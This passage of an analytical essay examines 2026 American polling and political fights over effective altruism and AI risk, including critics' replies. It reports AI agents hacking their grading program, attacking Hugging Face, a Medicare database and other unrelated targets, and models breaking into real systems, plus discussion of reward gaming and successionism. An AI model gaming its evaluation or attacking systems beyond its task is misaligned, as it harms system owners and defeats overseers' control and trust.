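A calculation shows how much a biased source should count. Say you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. An honest expert would warn you 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise your estimate to about 31%. Now suppose that someone pays her to give the warning, and she would do so 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real. Her warning is then not evidence either way, so your estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero.

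So at best, Sacks and Emil Michael could show that some warnings deserve no weight. To call the danger a hoax, as Trump did, they would need evidence that it isn't real. Silence from everyone the movement doesn't pay would be such evidence, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have spoken up, and they did not need the movement's money to become worried.

Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't easily check Coxon's account of what insiders believed, so it is fair to ask who trained him, who paid him and what he hoped to gain. Motives matter less for the Hugging Face attack, which happened whether or not Amodei wants to protect his company's lead.

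Most Americans seem to judge the warning separately from the people who give it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults both distrust the executives and share the fear that some of them have expressed. Only 26% told Politico that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Distrust of rich and powerful people has not been enough to make the fear go away.

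Sacks's better point is that donors can influence which dangers people think about. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The movement's donors had funded both organizations. YouGov found that year that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, and publicity from the letter and statement probably caused some of that concern. The two organizations may also have given people a way to interpret the Hugging Face attack. Someone who had never heard of AI escaping human control might have taken it for an ordinary hack.

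That explanation doesn't account for the other fears. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about "significant risks such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse". The question didn't mention extinction, yet the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. Donors who paid mostly for research and advocacy on existential risk are unlikely to have caused that rise.

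### Before it becomes law

Forlini's point about legislation is an inference about motive. Polls can't prove it, but they show why opponents of a law might want to act quickly.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. The Future of Life Institute had found similar support among Republicans in the spring, and Quinnipiac has no stake in the result. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes Reuters on a poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations. Ortutay and Sanders report that by late September, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

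Americans are less united about how far to go. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico found 48% in favor of a pause, with support at 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. Pollsters get more support for stopping when they don't also offer slowing down. Either way, the president's position is unpopular. He has argued mainly that America must stay ahead of China, but slightly under half of adults in the Associated Press poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI.

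Democrats could try to benefit from this. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. But only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better able to handle AI, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on it.

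An attack on a little-known movement could help prevent safety standards that 86% of the public wants, probably because so few people vote on the issue. A Republican senator can ignore what most voters tell a pollster if only 6% of them rank AI among their top two concerns. But she might find it hard to ignore an accusation that she is working with left-wing billionaires who care more about shrimp than families. The officials could therefore stop a bill by making it embarrassing for Republicans in Congress to support, even if voters remained just as afraid of AI.

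Forlini also reported a fear that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. That fear has some basis. In YouGov's polls, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. Concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Most of that gap may have opened before September, so the campaign can't be blamed for all of it. But the campaign could make the gap harder to close, because conservatives who hear that fear of AI is a liberal position have a new reason not to share it.

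The argument about motive has a weakness too. Trump's officials could both sincerely believe that effective altruists have too much influence and want to prevent regulation, and Sacks had held both views for at least a year. If the administration wanted only to draw attention away from AI's risks, it was odd to sign a safety accord six days after Forlini's article and have a task force study those risks.

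### What Americans know about effective altruism

Very few Americans knew what effective altruism was before officials began attacking it. Rethink Priorities, which is part of the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but the group estimated that only 1% to 2% really had.

People often claim to recognize things they have never heard of, and the meaning of "effective altruism" is easy to guess because both words are familiar. According to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, 19% of the 6,130 people in an earlier survey claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks. The researchers suspected that even 2.6% was too high.

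The collapse of FTX doesn't seem to have made many more people aware of effective altruism. In a follow-up survey after the scandal, about 16% claimed to know the term, compared with 19% earlier, a difference within the follow-up's margin of error. If a year of news about Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud didn't make effective altruism widely known, a few posts from Michael's office probably didn't either, though attacks from the White House and a Netflix series in the same autumn may have done more.

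Among the few who know the movement, opinion is fairly favorable. In the *Pulse 2024* survey, 70% of people who passed a loose test of awareness had a positive opinion and 22% a negative one. Among those who passed a strict test, 51% were positive and 38% negative. The people who knew the movement best may have liked it less, or some who passed the loose test may just have liked the sound of its name. The strict group was under 1% of the public. That would be fewer than 56 people in a sample the size of the 2025 survey, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

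The Economist put effective altruism on its cover in October 2026 as "this century's biggest idea". Singer, citing the magazine, writes that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it, and contrasts this with Trump's low approval. He doesn't give the percentage or the sample size. The result agrees with the 2024 survey, but the comparison with Trump is unfair. Almost every American has an opinion of the president, whereas people who have chosen to learn a philosophical movement's tenets are more likely than others to approve of it.

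Singer's claim that effective altruists agree with the public on AI is partly true, since both want more caution. But most people would give protecting workers the same priority as keeping AI under human control, and few effective altruists went into AI safety to protect workers.

### Did the attacks backfire?

Forlini said that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited Politico's 63%. But a single poll can't show growth, and most of the 2,000 people in this one had probably answered before the campaign started. The campaign began on Monday, September 14, and Common Dreams had published the 63% figure by Wednesday morning, which left little time to interview people and process their answers.

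Even if concern did rise in the second half of September, there were other obvious causes. Coxon's warning had spread widely, Amodei and Sam Altman had called for a slowdown, and more details of the attacks by AI agents were coming out. Someone who became frightened that month is much more likely to have heard about AI models breaking into computer systems than about a Pentagon office's dislike of effective altruism.

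Britain offers a rough comparison, since Trump's officials were not aiming their campaign at British voters. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found, after a week of warnings about AI, that worry was rising there too. Some Britons will have seen the American posts, but the warnings are a far simpler explanation. If the same warnings raised concern in both countries, they may explain the whole rise in America, without any backfire from the attacks.

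Polls that asked the same question before and after the campaign would be better evidence, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Quinnipiac comes closest, having asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed". According to Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans had already soured on AI. In February, 58% had told YouGov (2026) that they had little or no trust in it.

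Polls about the speed of AI development show a similar pattern. In a January Fox News poll, 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly, and in a late September Associated Press poll, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast. The two polls used different samples and wording, and the five-point difference over eight months is small.

These comparisons don't rule out a backfire, which might be too small for ordinary polls to detect. If the attacks reached one adult in ten and made one in ten of those people more worried about AI, national concern would rise by one percentage point. The Associated Press poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.1 points, so they could miss even a four-point rise.

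An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could randomly show some people the picture of Trump with the caption about effective altruism and show others an unrelated post, then ask everyone Politico's question about the risk to humanity. Both groups would have heard the same news about Hugging Face, so any difference beyond chance would come from the picture. If the picture raised the figure from 63% to 68%, the experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the increase.

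They would also need to look at Republicans and Democrats separately. If an attack made Republicans five points less worried and Democrats five points more worried, the national average would stay about the same, even though the attack had turned a shared worry into a partisan one, as Forlini's sources feared.

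## How effective altruists and their other critics responded, September to November 2026

Peter Singer, whose essay about a drowning child inspired effective altruism, answered the Department of War on October 20, 2026, five weeks after its post about Americanism. By then other effective altruists were arguing over how to defend themselves and whether to keep the name. Writers who disliked Trump were also attacking the movement, and some thought it had done far too little to restrain AI companies.

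### Singer's reply

Singer began with the lives that donors have saved through GiveWell's charities, which GiveWell estimates at over 340,000. This is an answer to anyone who thinks the movement achieves nothing, but a weaker one to the White House memo's complaint that effective altruists put foreigners first, because nearly all the people saved were foreigners.

He then cited research suggesting that Trump's cuts to foreign aid have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. If that is right, the cuts may have caused about as many deaths as GiveWell's top charities have prevented. Researchers make such estimates by modeling how many people a program was keeping alive and how many will die without it. GiveWell estimates lives saved in a similar way, so anyone who trusts one set of estimates has some reason to take the other seriously. Even if the cuts were a mistake, that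 does not mean the administration is wrong about AI.

Singer was not surprised that a government that had cut aid would attack a movement that gives it. Gyauch-Lewis had already rejected that explanation in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026), writing that the conflict was "not driven by Trump's hatred of the global poor". The dates support Gyauch-Lewis. The aid cuts began in early 2025, while Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael attacked the movement in 2026, during disputes about AI. Singer himself writes later in his reply that the movement's work on AI is what angered the administration.

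He also wrote that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for slower development. Officials had been accusing the movement of much the same thing. Michael was alarmed by the influence that Singer was proud of, but both probably overstated it, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk had little reason to take the movement's advice.

### Whether the warnings came true

Singer argues that the movement has been right about AI. He says it warned "as far back as a decade ago" that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted. As evidence he cites the attack on Hugging Face, another by OpenAI's agents on Australia's Medicare database, and break-ins by Anthropic's models.

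The warning was so general that it could hardly have been wrong, because computers have always done things nobody wanted. Norbert Wiener had also given a version of it in 1960. A fairer test would use warnings from about 2016 that named particular failures, such as those in Dario Amodei's paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

| Warning | Date | What had happened by fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system finds a way to score well without doing its task | 2016 | OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program grading them |
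| A system harms things that have nothing to do with its task | 2016 | The same agents attacked unrelated targets |
| A system behaves badly in a setting unlike the one it trained in | 2016 | Anthropic's models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation (a loose match) |
| Machines far more capable than people take control, and humanity dies out | 2014 or earlier | Nothing of the kind |

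The first two match well. The 2016 paper described a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so blocks its vision. Later that year OpenAI described a real case, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. So the warning partly described something researchers could already see. It was still useful, because one might have expected the problem to disappear in more capable systems, but it has persisted.

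The Anthropic incidents are harder to judge. People had connected the models to the internet by mistake, so people are partly to blame. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined. Those cases don't support effective altruists' most frightening warnings, which are about systems that deceive the people supervising them.

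The Hugging Face attack also complicates the older idea that an AI system would try to protect itself because it can't finish a task once it's switched off. Some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. This fits the reasoning behind that idea, since the group's success still served the goal, but not the popular picture of a machine that wants to survive for its own sake.

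People who correctly predicted how AI would go wrong deserve a hearing when they predict what comes next. But a model cheating on a test is very different from AI causing human extinction, so having predicted the cheating is only slight evidence that they are right about extinction. Singer seems to accept this, as he writes that he is not an "AI doomer" and believes AI can go well.

### Speak up, or change the name?

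Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that no one could speak for the whole movement, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted to use the attention to explain the movement better. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them," he said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He also said the movement was "on an up", pointing to attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. Attendance shows that committed members were not scared off, but it doesn't measure opinion outside the movement.

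Olvera, a former diplomat who joined the movement while posted to West Africa, complained on October 8 that much of it "isn't speaking up". Olvera said the headlines had left out most of the movement's work, including bans on the pesticides that people in poor farming countries use to kill themselves, campaigns to get lead out of paint and turmeric, and money for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine.

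Olvera also wanted to separate the movement from people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. William MacAskill has done this too, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book on their side, which he found disappointing. Olvera goes further and suspects, after many conversations, that more of these people believe in a real but smaller chance and "convey certainty to spur action". That suspicion is closer to Trump's "hoax" claim than anything else a friend of the movement wrote that fall. It would mean that some advocates exaggerate a danger they sincerely believe in. Conversations are weak evidence, but if Olvera is right, the public should trust the boldest warnings less.

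Andy Masley, who helped build the movement's network in Washington, disliked the kind of defense that Singer had just made. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) saw no need for more essays about how effective altruists "just want to do good". He thought critics object to a whole set of ideas about ethics, animals, minds and markets. He wanted defenders to explain the reasoning behind these ideas, because they look "completely insane" to someone who sees only the conclusions.

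Masley also advised people to promote the ideas without vouching for anyone who holds them, just as a person can explain why markets are useful without asking readers to trust capitalists. He would keep the name as a "bridge" to the ideas but stop calling the movement a community.

Masley's explanation of the ethics is useful against philosophical objections. It doesn't help much with the complaints about Washington, which concern what particular people did with particular grants, including who paid a senator's AI adviser.

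Many effective altruists had already given up the name. Compact's *Misanthropic altruism* dated this to scandals such as Sam Bankman-Fried's. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, people who once called themselves effective altruists had more recently begun to say only that they worked on AI safety, because they wanted political alliances too large for "a niche ideology". The writer called this shift a "tidal wave" and thought it dangerous to take it too far.

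Olvera notes that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism, and that the field is becoming a separate movement. These newcomers have no effective altruist label to drop, but people who did come through effective altruism are in a harder position. Jordan Schachtel had already accused Humans First of being effective altruism under a new name, and an effective altruist who quietly changed labels in October 2026 would have seemed to prove him right.

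MacAskill had proposed another course before the September attacks. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he wanted the movement to take on neglected questions about a world with very capable AI, instead of fading away or retreating to health and animals. These included who gains power from AI, how it changes what people believe, and whether AI systems themselves can be harmed. All of these are worth studying, but the last would have given the White House adviser more material on "machine minds".

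Other members wanted the old movement back. In the spring, Reardon was looking for a co-founder for a project to revive local groups, and wrote fondly of 2022, before FTX collapsed. So effective altruists already disagreed about their name and purpose when officials began attacking them, and the attacks mostly made the disagreement more urgent.

Johnston (2026) responded to the sudden wave of posts against AI safety organizations by investigating who was behind it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, he argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the posts for selfish reasons. He admitted that the AI safety organizations are well funded too. His argument, like David Sacks's case against the donors, is about motives and can't show who is right about AI.

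### Critics who also rejected Trump's reasons

The left-wing magazines had no sympathy for the administration. Futrelle wrote in The Nation (*What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, 2026) that Trump was worried about the stock market, and that Sacks and Breitbart were spreading a conspiracy theory about "globalist" control of AI. But he thought effective altruism's excesses were "far worse" than its alarm about AI.

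"Conspiracy theory" fairly describes the Breitbart version, in which effective altruists seek control of AI for the globalists. But it is too dismissive of the rest of what Sacks said, because a few donors did fund much of the field.

Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Earning to give does offer a flattering reason to become a billionaire. But under Singer's original argument, it is wrong to keep a fortune while children die from causes that are cheap to prevent, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away billions. Much of the Valley's elite, including Marc Andreessen, also never embraced the movement. The criticism is stronger if it is about power, because a billionaire who gives money away still decides what it pays for.

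Jacob Davis made a different criticism in Jacobin on November 23. He largely accepted the movement's founding idea and thought malaria nets were a better use of money than many charities, but he objected that effective altruists no longer spend most of their money that way. By his count, Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

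This appears to conflict with what Robinson told AFP two weeks earlier, that global health "gets much more money than AI" and has for many years. That was true in 2019, but in 2025 the movement's largest funder gave more than three times as much to long-term risks as to health. Counting GiveWell's other donors would narrow that gap and might close it. Robinson may also be right again for 2026, because Coefficient Giving planned to give GiveWell's programs $1 billion, more than it gave to all causes in 2025. Davis's figures also strengthen William Thibeau's complaint in Compact about $1.25 billion, because less of that money probably went to malaria medicine than the movement's older budgets would suggest.

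Davis then applied the movement's own test for choosing causes. He argued that AI safety isn't solvable for now, because researchers have no reliable plan for making advanced AI safe, and that it isn't neglected, because the field includes Anthropic, which by his account was worth around $1.5 trillion when it went public.

The second point is mistaken because investors buy Anthropic's shares expecting it to sell AI, and very little of that $1.5 trillion is for safety research. The first is stronger, though a donor could fund work on laws or computer security without a complete technical plan. Davis also says that safety research keeps making AI more capable. His best example is training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Paul Christiano helped develop the method partly for safety, and it did a great deal to make chatbots good enough to sell.

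Torres objected mainly to how the movement's leaders had behaved. An umbrella organization in the movement bought an estate in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million while its leaders talked about modest living. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved, that sum would save about 4,500 lives. The comparison is a little unfair, because the owner can sell the estate and get much of the money back, but effective altruists invented this kind of arithmetic and have no grounds to object when others apply it to them. Torres also reports, citing a whistleblower at a publicity firm, that MacAskill had up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*. None of this shows whether AI is dangerous, but it does give people a reason to ask who checks the leaders' spending.

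Faine Greenwood saw both effective altruists and the administration as obstacles to ordinary regulation. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) compared AI with drones. Aviation experts spent years on dull questions such as how to stop a drone from hitting a passenger jet. Greenwood asked readers to imagine that the government had instead left drones almost unregulated while donors paid young graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

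The comparison is a good argument for hiring people who have investigated real accidents. But the attack on Hugging Face was rather like the dogs getting hold of a drone. An agency of security engineers would still have to ask why the models attacked targets that nobody had given them, and the people who have studied that question longest mostly come from AI safety.

### Walmart and malaria

Stephen Moore, an economist who has advised Trump, objected to altruists in general. In *Do altruists make the world a better place?*, Moore (2026) wrote that Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, has arguably done more than anyone else to reduce poverty in America.

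The arithmetic can support Moore's argument. If a discount chain saves each of 10 million poor families $600 a year, the total is $6 billion a year, about seven times what Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025. Walton also made money this way, so the savings didn't depend on continued donations.

An effective altruist would ask what would have happened without him. Kmart and Target opened their first stores in 1962, the same year as Walmart, so poor families would probably have found low prices somewhere, if not quite as low. Businesses also have no reason to serve people who can't pay. GiveWell's grant in Borno paid for malaria medicine because many parents there couldn't afford it.

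Moore's view and the movement's are partly compatible. Coefficient Giving was the first big funder of the campaign to let developers build more housing in American cities, and that campaign relies on markets to bring rents down. Also, most people with a spare $100 can't use it to found a company like Walmart.

### Too close to the companies

The criticism closest to the opposite of the White House's appeared on November 19 in AI Frontiers, a magazine about AI risks and governance. Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. He wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead.

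His first charge is about conflicts of interest. Much of the wealth that effective altruists have made from AI companies may now go to organizations in the movement, including some that are supposed to monitor those companies.

Suppose donors have promised a tenth of Anthropic's shares to charity. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $150 billion. A law that slowed the company and cut its share price by a fifth would cost the charities $30 billion, or about 36 years of Coefficient Giving's grants at the 2025 rate. This would matter even if nobody were corrupt, because a nonprofit deciding whether to campaign for such a law would know that winning could shrink its future budget and reduce funding for the many other good causes its donors support.

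Selling the shares would remove this problem. Moving them into a charity, as Moskovitz did with his Anthropic stake, removes only the personal gain, because the charity still benefits when Anthropic does well.

Jobs are a less obvious tie between effective altruists and AI companies. Torres describes MacAskill's argument that a person may take a job at a harmful company if the good they do with the pay outweighs the harm, partly because someone else would do the same job anyway. Applied to AI, the argument implies that a worried researcher who turns down a job at Anthropic only leaves it to someone less careful. That may be true of one researcher, but it becomes doubtful when hundreds of talented people reason the same way, because a company can't easily replace all of them, and together they may make it faster as well as safer.

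Williams's second charge, about handing the future to AI, concerns what people in AI safety sometimes call successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. Dan Hendrycks made a related argument in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in the same magazine. He warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

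Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness could easily reach that conclusion. Suppose a trillion contented AI minds could exist, and each counted for a hundredth as much as a person. Together they would count as much as 10 billion people, more than are alive now, so replacing humanity with them would be an improvement by that measure. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk is compatible with the idea, because it refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines.

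Few effective altruists have said they want this. MacAskill's definition of the movement rules out violating anyone's rights in pursuit of the good, which would exclude killing everyone. Most of the movement's AI funding also goes to attempts to keep machines under human control. Still, a person who thinks AI successors might be fine has less reason to insist on stopping, so it is reasonable to ask people who build or oversee AI whether they hold that view.

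Williams and the White House agree on this point and disagree only about the industry. The September memo's line about machine minds is a cruder version of the same worry.

Hendrycks's own case also counts against the idea that the movement's money makes people timid. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which got most of its funds from Open Philanthropy, yet he attacked the movement's philosophy. He has industry ties too, having advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

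### Obstructing the industry or serving it

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether effective altruists mainly hold AI companies back or help them.

| Evidence | Signs that they hold companies back | Signs that they help companies |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Money for groups that have campaigned for a pause or for strict laws | $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, and research that also made models more useful |
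| Shares | Investors can press a company to be careful | Donors' wealth rises with Anthropic's share price |
| Jobs | Some probably signed July's statement asking for help to slow down | Skilled people help to build the most powerful models |
| Bills | Support for laws that most large AI companies fought | The laws let companies keep training new models |

The bills are the most useful of these, because supporters have to take a public position that may cost somebody money. California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. *The past and future of AI safety*, a hostile commentary, says that Hendrycks and his center, which co-sponsored the bill, drafted it "in all but name". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, got several of them, and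 then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The commentary also claims that nearly everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill, naming Nancy Pelosi and the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. These were important opponents, but both houses of the legislature passed the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The episode is inconvenient for Williams because an organization financed by the movement's main funder wanted a tougher law than Anthropic did.

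Political donations are further evidence of this. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* recommended two Democratic congressional candidates to readers who care about AI safety, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener wrote SB 1047 and the milder SB 53. The RAISE Act and SB 53 mostly require large companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither limits how fast a company can improve its models.

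Both accusations can be partly true, because people can sincerely want an industry to be more careful and still find it very hard to want it to shrink. The White House is right that effective altruists have paid for efforts to put rules on AI companies, including some rules that most of the industry did not want. Williams has a good case that the movement's money and careers now depend on companies he wants stopped.

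SB 1047 can't show how far that goes, because Anthropic's shares were worth far less in 2024. A better test would be a bill that Anthropic opposed and that put a binding limit on how quickly companies could improve their models. Williams would have to reconsider if the groups that Coefficient Giving funds campaigned for the bill anyway, but he would seem to have been right if one group after another found fault with its wording. Donors who want people to trust the result could sell their Anthropic shares before such a bill is introduced.
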